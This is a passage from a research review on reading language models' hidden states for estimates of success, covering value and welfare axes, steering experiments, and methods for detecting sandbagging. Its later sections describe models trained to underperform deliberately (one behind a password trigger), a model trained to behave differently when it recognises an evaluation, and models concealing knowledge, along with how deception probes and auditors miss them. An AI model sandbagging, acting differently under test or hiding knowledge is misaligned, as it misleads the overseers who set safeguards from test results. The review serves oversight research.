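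The value neurons are only moderately accurate as forecasts. At the end of the prompt, their AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, using the share of coordinates that gave the best result. Question length alone reached 0.62 and beat the value neurons on both sets for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. After the model had finished its response, the AUROC rose above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems, but by then the probe may only be detecting whether the answer is correct.

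### Can a probe find the step that went wrong?

A probe that closely follows the chance of success should show where a failing solution became hopeless. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They split each solution to a hard mathematics problem into steps of at least 400 tokens, then sampled continuations from many of these steps to measure the success rate.

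The researchers sorted the wrong solutions into three kinds. In some, the problem was out of the model's reach from the start. Others could still have succeeded at every measured point. The rest had a fatal step, after which the measured success rate never rose above 10% again.

A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. For the larger model, even at the end of the solution, the probe gave 81% of the solutions with a fatal step at least a 50% chance of being correct. It made the same mistake with 47% of the solutions that could still have succeeded. So the probe was more often wrong about solutions whose true value had already fallen to almost zero.

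The researchers then trained probes to locate the fatal step, and compared them with a rule that ignores the hidden states and always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution. The median fatal step came 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. On 2,289 new solutions from the smaller model, a probe trained directly on the position of the fatal step never beat the rule in ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states seem to contain a little information about the fatal step's position beyond what the rule captures.

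A probe trained on the measured success rates did no better. It fell below the rule for both models, and its typical error at individual steps was larger than the error from always predicting zero. This is the most direct test of whether a probe follows value through a response.

In the larger model, however, the probe for the final answer gave lower readings at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions, which is some evidence that the estimate does update. The smaller model showed no detectable difference, but it had only about a tenth as many cases. The test could also have missed a real signal, because Subhnil and colleagues read some hidden states from before the end of the step they were meant to represent and based their labels on only 4 to 16 continuations per point. They think the noisy labels are the bigger problem and that a better probe might still succeed.

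For now, an overseer with a grader would do better to sample continuations. A simulated search that measured about seven points per solution came within two steps of the fatal step in 80% of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the search used the same measurements that had defined the fatal steps.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

Researchers have found clearer temporal-difference signals in simple games where the model sees every reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first, left or right, led to an apple or an orange, and the second led to some number of points. The prompt listed all earlier rounds and their points, so the model could learn, without any change to its weights, which choices earned the most points.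 It often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

The researchers simulated a learner that keeps an action value for each choice and updates it with

δ = r + γ·max Q(next, a) − Q(current, chosen action)

where r is the points just received and the maximum is over the next available choices. If the learner expects 2 points from going left, and left leads to an orange from which the best choice is worth 5, the error is +3 with γ at 1, even though no points have arrived yet. This learner predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate points.

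To find matching signals inside Llama, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few features out of a large set. Single features are often easier to interpret than single coordinates of the hidden state. The feature that best matched the simulated learner's error had a correlation of 0.58 with it. Switching that feature off before each choice made Llama play worse and less like the simulated learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make Llama play less like the simulated learner.

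In another task, Llama read the moves and rewards of a simulated learner navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted its next moves. Four features correlated at 0.75 or higher with the learner's errors, and switching them off made Llama's predictions much worse. The values here were the learner's, so the signal need not be about Llama's own prospects.

Features in Llama also tracked prediction errors in a third task, which had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of named points, and the features tracked the errors of a learner that was predicting which points would come up later, with a correlation of up to 0.60. Temporal-difference learning may therefore be a general prediction tool that models acquire in pretraining and apply to reward when the text contains it.

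This setting differs from reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. In the games, Llama can read the rewards, and whatever it learns lasts only as long as the prompt. A model that solves a mathematics problem after reinforcement learning usually sees no reward while it works, so it has to judge its progress from its own reasoning, using what it learned in training. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each game and note that these can't identify temporal-difference signals in arbitrary tasks. Their results show that a language model can compute something like a temporal-difference error, but not that it does so while reasoning.

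*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) shows how hard it is to extend the method to reasoning. It trained autoencoders on high-reward and low-reward responses from reinforcement learning to find features of good reasoning, but the features mostly separated responses that contained a complete, well-formed answer from those that didn't. A classifier based on word frequencies separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83, and one given only the text's structure reached 0.70. Completeness is a particular problem for tests of step-by-step updating, because a solution becomes more complete as the model writes it, whether or not it is right.

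## Does the model act on the estimate?

A reading can track a model's chances of success without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering the model along a direction, or removing the direction, and watching whether the behaviour changes. Jiang and colleagues' work on the value axis (2026) and the maze study in *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) both found directions that seem to register whether things are going well or badly, and steered models along them.

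### Reading the value axis on new tasks

Jiang and colleagues built their axis, v, from a guessing game by comparing Qwen's hidden states before and after a paragraph satisfies a secret rule. They score a passage by averaging the cosine between v and each token's hidden state. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If hidden states had only two numbers and v were (0, 2), a token at (3, 4) would have a cosine of 0.8 and a token at (4, 3) would have a cosine of 0.6, neither of which is a probability of success.

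In the guessing game, a high reading could partly reflect a token's position. The experiments on AIME competition problems avoid this by comparing two replies at the same position. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 455 problems, appended the question "Do you think your answer is correct?", and compared the reading on the reply "yes" with the reading on "no". The reading was higher on "yes". It was higher on "no" when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, which shows that the axis doesn't simply respond to affirmative words. Readings from the ten tokens before the reply also separated confident cases from unconfident ones, with an AUROC above 0.75.

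The reading on the axis also changes during a solution. Of 4,550 AIME solutions, the researchers counted 1,584 as backtracking because they contained a phrase such as "wait" or "actually". These solutions had lower average readings than the others at the same stage. The reading fell sharply just before the model backtracked, so the phrase itself can't have caused the fall.

The results on code are less clear. For 225 LeetCode programming problems, the researchers compared a correct solution with corrupted versions of it, measuring the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. Shuffling the lines gave the largest separation (1.05), followed by replacing the variable names with single letters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. The axis is a poor estimate of correctness because it reacts more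 to renaming variables, which doesn't change what a program does, than to real bugs. Part of what it picks up may be how orderly the code looks.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at which tokens the axis itself makes more likely, but the list offers little support for any interpretation. They highlight Chinese phrases meaning "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points". The top two entries mean "other issues" and "omission", and the list also contains "can't rule out" and fragments of people's names.

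### Steering along the value axis

The researchers then added multiples of the axis to the layer 21 hidden states of every prompt and response token. They gave 400 partial AIME solutions to Qwen and asked whether each would reach the right answer. Steering towards high value produced more "yes" replies, and steering towards low value produced fewer. The effect reversed, as it should, when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect. In full AIME solutions, high-value steering reduced backtracking and low-value steering increased it.

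On the LeetCode problems, pushing upward gave shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a function expects). Pushing downward gave longer programs with rambling comments. In one example, the upward push removed the type hints without changing the algorithm, while the downward push added a long paragraph of comments on why the approach might work.

The researchers repeated the tests at every layer from 20 upward, with pushes of up to half the average size of a hidden state, and found effects in the expected directions at several layers, not only layer 21. So steering along the axis can change whether the model continues or reconsiders, which is the decision a value estimate should inform. None of the steering tests measured accuracy, though. If the axis represents the model's belief about success, a falsely high reading should make the model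 stick with approaches that aren't working, and accuracy should fall most on problems where its first idea is wrong.

### What training does to the reading

A goal can come from training as well as from the prompt. To test whether the axis reflects such goals, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Each copy learned to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five. The researchers then placed each option in the model's response and took a reading on the axis. Before training, the preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials, about chance level. After training, it did in 36.2%, with increases in 44 of the 50 copies. The change also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word.

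Nothing in the training mentioned value, so this is a real finding, but the behaviour changed much more than the reading did. The copies went from choosing the preferred word 27% of the time to 88%. In roughly half of all trials, then, a model would pick its preferred word even though another option had a higher reading. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis could help auditors measure a model's goals or preferences without trusting its own account, but at this level of agreement auditors using it would often identify the wrong preference.

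The researchers' explanation is that the axis follows the assistant's confidence in its own course rather than how attractive an option is. Preference training hardly changed readings taken on the words in the user's message, before the model had chosen anything (from 19.3% to 20.2%). Steering an option towards high value in the user's message also didn't make the model choose it more often.

A second direction from the same guessing-game conversations, the "boundary axis", did influence the model's choices, unlike the first. It contrasts hidden states from the first paragraph written after a +1 with those from the paragraph that received the +1. Steering an option along this axis raised the model's rate of choosing that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. After preference training, the axis's readings for the preferred word rose in the user's message as well as in the response. The researchers interpret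 the axis as representing how good something is in general. Two reasonable ways of subtracting hidden states from the same game therefore produced different quantities.

The learned preferences also affected other work. When told to use its preferred word in a program's names, a model wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Control words had no such effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. One problem was to find the largest possible number of a certain kind of divisor, given a limit on prime factors. The model that preferred "keyboard" wrote a terse solution using that word and a better-explained one using "harmonica". Both are wrong, since with a limit of eight they return 9 and 256, and the right answer is 18. An overseer who took brevity, or the value reading behind it, as a sign of likely success would trust the first program more for no good reason.

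Fine-tuning on worked answers to GSM8K or to multiple-choice science questions also raised Qwen's readings on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but not on the competition problems in MATH-500. The researchers interpret this as greater confidence in the trained domain, but the readings may equally have risen because answers in the trained format had become more familiar.

### Political questions and recognised tests

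The value axis gives low readings on politically sensitive prompts from Chatbot Arena, but only after post-training. Jiang and colleagues read the axis at the last token before the response and sorted the prompts into quarters by their readings. A third of the prompts in the highest quarter were requests for information from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest. Open-ended requests made up 54% of the highest quarter and 72% of the lowest.

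The lowest-scoring prompts included "Is Taiwan China?" A model trained to handle such questions carefully may be unlikely to find an answer that satisfies everyone. But the lowest group also included a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. A model of this size can surely write one, so the low score can't reflect a lack of ability. It may instead reflect that the request doesn't specify what makes a synopsis good. The contrast with the base model also calls for some caution, because the researchers built the axis from the post-trained model, and the same direction may represent something else in the base model's hidden states.

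The evaluation experiment used a larger model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. Another team had fine-tuned a version of it on documents about "Wood Labs", a fictional company that evaluates AI systems, and trained it to write type hints only when it recognised an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for the original Nemotron, then gave both versions coding questions with a system prompt that either mentioned access to Wood Labs or described an ordinary deployment.

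The original model's readings were about the same in both conditions. The fine-tuned model's were higher for Wood Labs, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7. If the readings follow a bell curve, a random Wood Labs prompt would have a higher reading than a random deployment prompt about 69% of the time. In Qwen, a higher value went with *fewer* type hints, but the fine-tuned model's readings were higher in the setting where it had learned to add them. If the axis works similarly in the two models, it therefore does more than control how terse the code is.

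Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may associate evaluation with expected reward, or evaluation tasks may have clearer criteria for success, such as including a type hint. An overseer could conclude that the model treats its grader as special only if the first explanation is correct, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The *Swan Lake* prompt and the high readings on data extraction make the second at least as plausible.

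### The functional welfare axis

Han and colleagues marked the tiles of their maze with emojis chosen to avoid pleasant or unpleasant associations. A ruler gives a reward, a card index gives a punishment, and a receipt gives a very small penalty per step. According to Williams, the prompts never show the model the whole maze. Each prompt gives the model's coordinates and what lies to the north, east, south and west, and the model answers with one letter.

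After training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the maze, the researchers averaged its hidden states over paths that ended on a punished tile and subtracted the average over all other paths. This gave a direction for punished tiles, and they computed one for rewarded tiles the same way. They included paths ending on neutral tiles because otherwise each subtraction would have been the reverse of the other, making the two directions exact opposites. The directions still came out nearly opposite, even when the researchers subtracted only the average over neutral paths.

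The two directions are "nearly opposite" at the layer where the effect is greatest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with the released code in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* and found a lowest cosine of −0.948, almost identical to the −0.947 that Han and colleagues report. Both figures come from a layer near the end of the model. Averaged across layers, the cosine in Han and colleagues' study is only −0.21.

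The ruler emoji may have better associations than the card index emoji, so Han and colleagues swapped which one earned the reward and got the same effects. They also varied the model's size and family and the training algorithm. The effects appeared even in models with no post-training.

Steering towards reward or punishment had effects much like those of steering along the value axis, even in models that never saw the maze. Steering towards punishment caused backtracking, uncertainty and refusals, and made a model write more negatively. Steering towards reward had the opposite effects. The punishment direction also made words about failure and impossibility more likely.

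The axis also tracks success outside the maze. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the reward direction was more active on right answers and the punishment direction on wrong ones. The same pattern held among answers with similar confidence. If a model is 80% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, the axis tends to read higher on those 70 than on the 30 wrong ones, so it contains information that the confidence does not. As with other probes, that information may be the difficulty of the question.

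In models that had never trained on the maze, the axis did not track success in the maze. We would expect this if the axis estimates goal success, because these models were never trained to treat a ruler as a goal. It would be much harder to explain if the axis instead responded to particular emojis or positions.

A value function should also reflect how much reward a path earns. Two paths can both end on a ruler, which is rewarded, but one that gets there in two steps earns more than one that first crosses several punished tiles. Han has said that it is not known whether the axis tracks a path's total reward, but expects it to separate high-reward paths from low-reward ones. The published tests concern how paths end, so they show that the axis distinguishes good endings from bad ones, but not that it keeps a running estimate of reward.

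### Pushing a direction and relying on it

Steering shows that a model responds when someone changes its hidden states, but not whether it relies on the direction without that intervention. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the direction.

The researchers had models play a text maze in which a wind is certain to carry the player to a tile worth either +15 or −15. In half the games, a message three steps earlier reveals where the wind will lead. They subtracted the hidden states for bad outcomes from those for good ones to get a direction, which is similar to the reward and punishment directions but not identical.

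In Qwen3-4B, a bad announcement changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and a good one changed about 24%. The researchers then left out the announcement and pushed the hidden states along the direction by as much as a bad announcement normally moves them. This changed only 3.8% of moves, compared with at most 1% for each of eight random directions. A push six times as large changed about half of all moves, so strong steering can make a minor influence look like a major one.

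Removing the direction at one layer had even less effect, reducing the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303 on the researchers' scale. Steering with the direction could change the untrained model's behavior, but the model's normal reaction to good and bad announcements hardly depended on it.

Training on the maze changed this:

| | Before maze training | After maze training |
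|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of the accuracy in predicting remaining reward | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in the model's reaction to the announcement when the direction is removed at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| AUROC for good and bad outcomes, announced | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of the same direction, unannounced | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The first two rows support the idea that reinforcement learning builds on an existing direction, makes it more like a value estimate and increases its influence on behaviour. They also weaken an inference the earlier study drew from steering effects in a model that never trained on the maze. Those effects show that the direction is available in that model, but the model may not have been using it.

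In the games in the last two rows, the model saw its score change right after the wind, so it knew the outcome either way. The reading still depended heavily on whether a message had announced that outcome beforehand. When the researchers replayed a game with the opposite announcement and changed nothing else, the average gap between good and bad outcomes reversed. Value in the strict sense depends only on what can still happen, so two players on the same tile with the same score and the same moves left should have the same value, whatever they heard three steps ago. An overseer who set an alarm on this reading could get different results for identical situations.

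Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chooses a move, in one or three layers. The model could have reconstructed the information from earlier tokens, so they may have underestimated the direction's importance. They also did only one training run with the settings that reproduced the original result.

### One signal or several?

The two axes come from different procedures but have similar effects, which suggests that both reflect a single general signal of whether things are going well or badly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a position paper, takes this view of the welfare axis, noting that steering changes confidence, backtracking and refusals "in lockstep".

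But steering can change several things at once even if no single internal variable controls them all. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, larger than those in the main experiments on either axis. It compared a "commit" direction, tied to whether the model backtracks, with a separate direction for confidence. Steering along the commit direction changed the models' stated confidence by less than one point on average on a scale from 0 to 9, however confident the model was initially. Steering downward along the confidence direction changed it by more than two points in almost every group. In these models, the tendency to carry on and the reported confidence seem to be controlled largely separately. The value axis may combine them because of how the researchers built it, or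 because an 8-billion-parameter model separates them less.

*desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes two roles of the welfare axis. The axis tracks whether the model is succeeding, and it also triggers reactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. Steering changes both, so a model pushed upward while it is failing may become calmer because it now falsely believes it has succeeded. The essay recommends testing whether a steered model can still tell success from failure, a test that would also suit the value axis.

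### Belief or tone?

Steering towards high value might make the model write more assertively without changing what it expects. It would then write "yes, that's correct" more often, rarely write "wait" and leave out explanatory comments. A more hesitant tone would have the opposite effects and lead to more refusals. Tone alone could therefore produce every steering effect in the two studies. The reversed question about incorrect answers rules out a bias towards saying yes, but not a change in tone.

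The way Jiang and colleagues built their axis adds to the suspicion. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the player's turns and told it to state the rule confidently once the player had found it. The axis therefore comes from Qwen's hidden states as it read another model's portrayal of a player becoming sure of the rule. Both halves of the subtraction come from a paragraph after the discovery, which should cancel some of the difference in tone, but perhaps not all of it.

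The readings are harder to explain by tone, because readings on the value axis differ between prompts before the model writes anything, and readings on the welfare axis separate right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. Still, a single direction can mix several components, and the component that predicts success need not be the one that changes behaviour. Some probes, for example, predict correctness even though steering along them has no effect.

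A better test would use decisions with consequences, such as whether to accept the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered. If steering changes a model's expectation, steering it downward should make the model decline contracts it would otherwise accept, even in one-word replies, which leave no room for tone. It should also make the model switch to another method when one is available, whereas a model that was only hesitant would hedge and continue with the same method.

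### Which estimate is it?

If these directions carry an estimate, correctness is the least likely thing for them to estimate. Renaming variables lowers the reading on the value axis even though the program still works, and preference training raises it for words that are neither right nor wrong. Right answers do produce higher readings on the welfare axis, but giving the right answer is also the goal when someone asks a factual question, so those readings could reflect meeting the goal.

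A goal-success estimate explains more of the evidence. The welfare axis tracks success in the maze only after a model has learned to pursue the rewarded tile. The value axis rises on a preferred word when the assistant writes it but not when the user does, so it may follow the assistant's prospects in particular. A direction for how well anyone in the text is doing, like the emotion directions in Claude, would be less likely to differ between the assistant and the user.

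Williams lists things such directions might represent besides pleasure or displeasure, such as preferences, judgements of what is valuable, and beliefs about whether a desire has been satisfied. A belief of this last kind is close to a goal-success estimate, and would be more useful to an overseer than a preference, because a model can prefer an outcome it doesn't expect to reach. Raising an option's value in the prompt doesn't make Qwen choose it, which is evidence against the value axis representing a preference.

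Goal success is an appealing explanation partly because it is flexible. Nobody can observe a model's goal directly, so researchers can explain almost any reading by choosing the goal afterwards. They can attribute a low reading on *Swan Lake* to an unclear goal and a high one on Wood Labs to a clear goal. The explanation would be more convincing if they specified the goal first and predicted the reading from it, as they did with modest success in the experiments with preferred words.

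The value estimate may still track the grader's reward rather than the user's goal. Han and colleagues found that most of their effects persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and no grader scores its attempts. That makes a dedicated signal for the grader's approval less likely. But in both of the tasks that produced the axes, pursuing the goal and earning the reward were the same thing. The player's only aim was to get a +1, and the only goal in the maze was to reach the rewarded tiles. To separate the two, researchers would have to change what the model believes its grader rewards, keep the user's request the same, and see whether the reading follows the reward or the request.

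## Could the estimate reveal deliberate underperformance?

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a task or test. This matters most in tests of dangerous skills, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model hides its ability to help with a biological attack, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

A model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, through a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, or that a malicious developer could train a model to sandbag to fool evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, checks whether they can sandbag (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). The institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when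 told to, but has no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

### Three ways to get a question wrong

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a chemistry question. It may have failed honestly, with a low estimate of its chances. It may have made an overconfident error, with a high estimate. Or it may be sandbagging, which means that it represents the right answer internally and gives another. In theory, four readings should come out as follows:

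| | Forecast before answering | Correctness estimate for the answer it gives | Correctness estimate for the right answer | Goal-success estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Overconfident error | High | High | Low | High |
| Sandbagging | High, if it tracks ability | Low | High | High, if failing is the goal |

When a model gives a wrong answer, a high forecast fits both overconfidence and sandbagging. So does a high estimate of goal success, because an overconfident model predicts that it will be right, while a sandbagging model predicts that it will fail as intended. A low estimate that the given answer is correct rules out overconfidence, but it fits an honest failure as well as it fits sandbagging.

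Comparing the model's estimates can help distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake. If the forecast is high but the estimate for the written answer is low, the model probably expected to be able to answer but doesn't expect its answer to be right. It may have made an honest mistake and noticed too late, but then its goal-success estimate should also have fallen, whereas a model that is trying to fail should still have a high one. This last comparison relies on the goal-success estimate, which researchers do not yet know how to interpret.

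On a multiple-choice question, an overseer can also read the model's correctness estimate for each option. Suppose the estimates for options A to D are 0.04, 0.91, 0.03 and 0.02, the right answer is B, and the model answers C. An overconfident model would have had its highest estimate on C. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove deliberate underperformance, because hidden states sometimes contain evidence for the right option even when a model makes an honest mistake.

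The forecast in that column helps only if it also tracks what the model is able to do and misses what it is going to do. A perfect forecast would not help because, like a critic's value, it would be low before both a sandbagged answer and an honest failure. A probe that mostly measures how hard a question is for the model might meet this condition. That would be a weakness in a probe meant to predict the current attempt, but it could be an advantage here.

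### Asking again

An overseer can also repeat the question in a setting that gives the model no reason to fail. The model should then answer correctly if it was sandbagging, but repeat its error if it was overconfident.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design. It asks each question twice, once plainly and once as part of a supposed test of dangerous capabilities. In the test version, the prompt tells the model that it has answered 10 questions correctly so far, that models with more than 10 correct answers will have their capacity for sabotage removed, and that it must score low on this question to stay in use. The comparison includes only questions that the model got right when asked plainly.

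The filter makes sense because a model can't withhold an answer it doesn't have, but it also keeps questions the model passed by luck. Suppose an honest model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 questions. About 50 questions would get through the filter, and the model would fail about 25 of them the second time, regardless of what was in the prompt about dangerous capabilities. Asking the plain version twice would show how large a drop to expect from luck.

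A changed answer alone is weak evidence of sandbagging. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares models' answers in original and altered contexts on six benchmarks, and finds that stable answers are more likely to be correct. Models may have had little basis for most of their unstable answers. Changes are suspicious when a model's answers consistently go from wrong to right once its reason to fail is removed.

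Re-asking also depends on finding a setting in which the model stops sandbagging. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to underperform on mathematics questions in English but answer normally in every other language, so translating the questions would be enough to expose it. Other models are harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues ran a contest in which one team built five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team tried to identify those two. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on a broad range of tests unless the prompt began with a particular string of meaningless tokens, which the second team had almost no chance of finding by rewording questions.

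### Counting the missing passes

If an overseer can't catch individual answers, the total may still be revealing. Suppose a probe calibrated on a model's honest work gives 0.8 on each of 200 questions in a test of dangerous skills. The expected number of passes is 200 × 0.8 = 160. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.7

The model passes 110, which is 50 fewer than expected, or about 8.8 standard deviations below the expected number, so chance can't explain the shortfall. A model that could pass 160 and deliberately failed 31% of those would produce this result.

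A miscalibrated probe could also produce this shortfall. If the model's true pass rate on these questions is 55%, it should pass about 110 without sandbagging. The probe's error would then be 0.25, and a probe used on an unfamiliar kind of question can be off by more than that. The shortfall is also weaker evidence if the results aren't independent. If the 200 questions formed 20 groups of ten, and the model always passed or failed each group as a whole, the standard deviation would be about 17.9 and the shortfall only 2.8 standard deviations.

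To check the probe, the overseer could give the model 200 harmless calibration questions similar to the test in subject, format and difficulty. If the model passed about 160, miscalibration would be a less likely explanation for the shortfall. But this works only if the model answers the calibration questions honestly. If it sandbags on them too, a probe fitted to its results will learn to predict the failures, and the shortfall will disappear. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for deception probes. The more closely the calibration questions resemble the test, the harder it is to be sure that the model isn't also sandbagging on them.

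One model in their contest, Yew, was a harmless copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The auditors expected it to be more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model they had for comparison, found its failures suspicious, and gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging. They may have overstated their confidence, because the rules rewarded confident accusations. A probe that overestimates a model's ability would lead an overseer to the same mistake.

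Fine-tuning gives a more direct measure of hidden ability. In the contest, training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the test in question. It also raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that the model had been sandbagging. Still, a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can train it and use the higher score.

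A multiple-choice score well below chance can be evidence of deliberate underperformance, even without a probe. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 10 would be very unlikely unless the model recognized right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this test from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to identify people who feign impairment. When told to underperform, the small models it studied tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, so the test missed them. But Bloom and Cooney, in *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, report that two Llama models fell well below chance on multiple-choice questions when told to imitate a very weak model. The test would still miss a model that copied a weaker model's real scores.

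### Flagging single answers

Suppose an overseer screens 10,000 answers, of which 50 (0.5%) are sandbagged. The detector catches 80% of the sandbagged answers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Number of answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged | 50 | 40 |
| Honest | 9,950 | about 498 |

Only 40 of about 538 flags, or 7%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the overseer would need to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.4%.

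The same detector does much better if the sandbagging is concentrated in one test. On a 200-question test where the model sandbags on 60 questions, it would flag about 55 answers, 48 of them sandbagged and 7 honest, compared with about 10 for an honest model. A detector that is too unreliable to judge single answers can therefore still show that something is wrong with a whole test, provided its false alarms don't also cluster there.

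### Probes on models that underperform

Researchers have mostly tested deception probes on sandbagging models. To train a deception probe, they have a model produce or read true statements in the role of an honest person and false statements in the role of a dishonest one, then fit a linear probe to distinguish the model's hidden states in the two cases.

Bloom and Cooney's team at the AI Security Institute tried this on Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed the model to do badly on hacking exercises that involve using software tools to find a hidden string of text. The probe separated sandbagged from normal attempts with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while another model that read the transcripts reached only 0.74. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 88% of sandbagged attempts and wrongly flagged 2% of normal ones. At those rates, about 18% of flags on the 10,000 answers above would be correct. This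 estimate is rough because the team had only 17 sandbagged attempts to test.

A commenter on the post objected that the probe might detect the instruction to underperform, which stays in the model's context, rather than the underperformance itself. A member of the team replied that the probe probably captures something like lying or wrongness, but conceded that the evidence for this wasn't strong. If the reply is right, the probe is partly a correctness estimate. The team then trained four models to underperform without instructions in the prompt, and the probes detected noticeably less of it.

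In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, deception probes gave mixed results:

| Model | Type | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | Raised scores on many tests |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | No higher when sandbagging than when unlocked |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | False alarms on the double negatives |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | False alarm, caused by too narrow a set of conversations for comparison |

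The probe gave Cedar higher deception scores when it sandbagged than when the researchers supplied the password, even among answers that were equally correct or incorrect, so the probe was detecting more than wrong answers. On tic-tac-toe, though, it tended to give higher scores when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Before they could train the models themselves, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round. Probes that they later trained specifically on sandbagging also missed Oak.

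*Did you lie?* gives more reason for caution. Cooney and colleagues re-examined the study whose method both of these teams had followed, which had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a mistake in how its code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. They also tested detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to conceal a behaviour, including the mathematics sandbagger. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors that don't read the model's reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on the instructed lies and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models.

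Larger probes trained on more varied data can do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on about 150,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. In one experiment, similar to the comparison of estimates described earlier, they asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times. If it gave the same answer every time, they kept the question and treated that answer as the model's belief. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer, and asked whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. For nearly all the larger models, the best probe almost perfectly separated answers under pressure that matched the earlier belief from those that didn't.

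In several of those models, the probability the model assigned to admitting the change worked about as well as the probe, so the hidden states added little. The experiment also makes a model yield to a hint, which is different from making it hide an ability.

The mathematics sandbagger was the only model with a hidden goal that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes classified badly. The AUROC was 0.63 when the model denied underperforming on purpose, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example, the model may not believe that it sandbags, in which case its denial is not a lie. This is an argument for reading expected success instead, because a model can represent that it is able to solve an equation without having any beliefs about its own habits.

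### Knowledge that a model withholds

A model that gives a wrong answer can have a correctness estimate for the right one only if it still represents the right answer. Early evidence that this happens came from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023), which studied "quirky" models trained to misreport what they know. According to *Split Personality Training*, linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' hidden states even when their outputs were wrong.

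*MechELK* (2026) reports a method that identifies hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is incorrect or evasive. "Incorrect" also covers honest mistakes, so this figure is not a detection rate for sandbagging. If the method also finds the right answer behind most ordinary errors, finding it is weak evidence that the model withheld it on purpose. The overseer would have to compare how often the method finds the right answer behind wrong ones in the test of dangerous skills and in similar harmless work.

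Hidden states may not be the easiest place to look for knowledge a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They compared methods that read hidden states with methods that need only the text. The most effective were text-only methods that wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model finish it.

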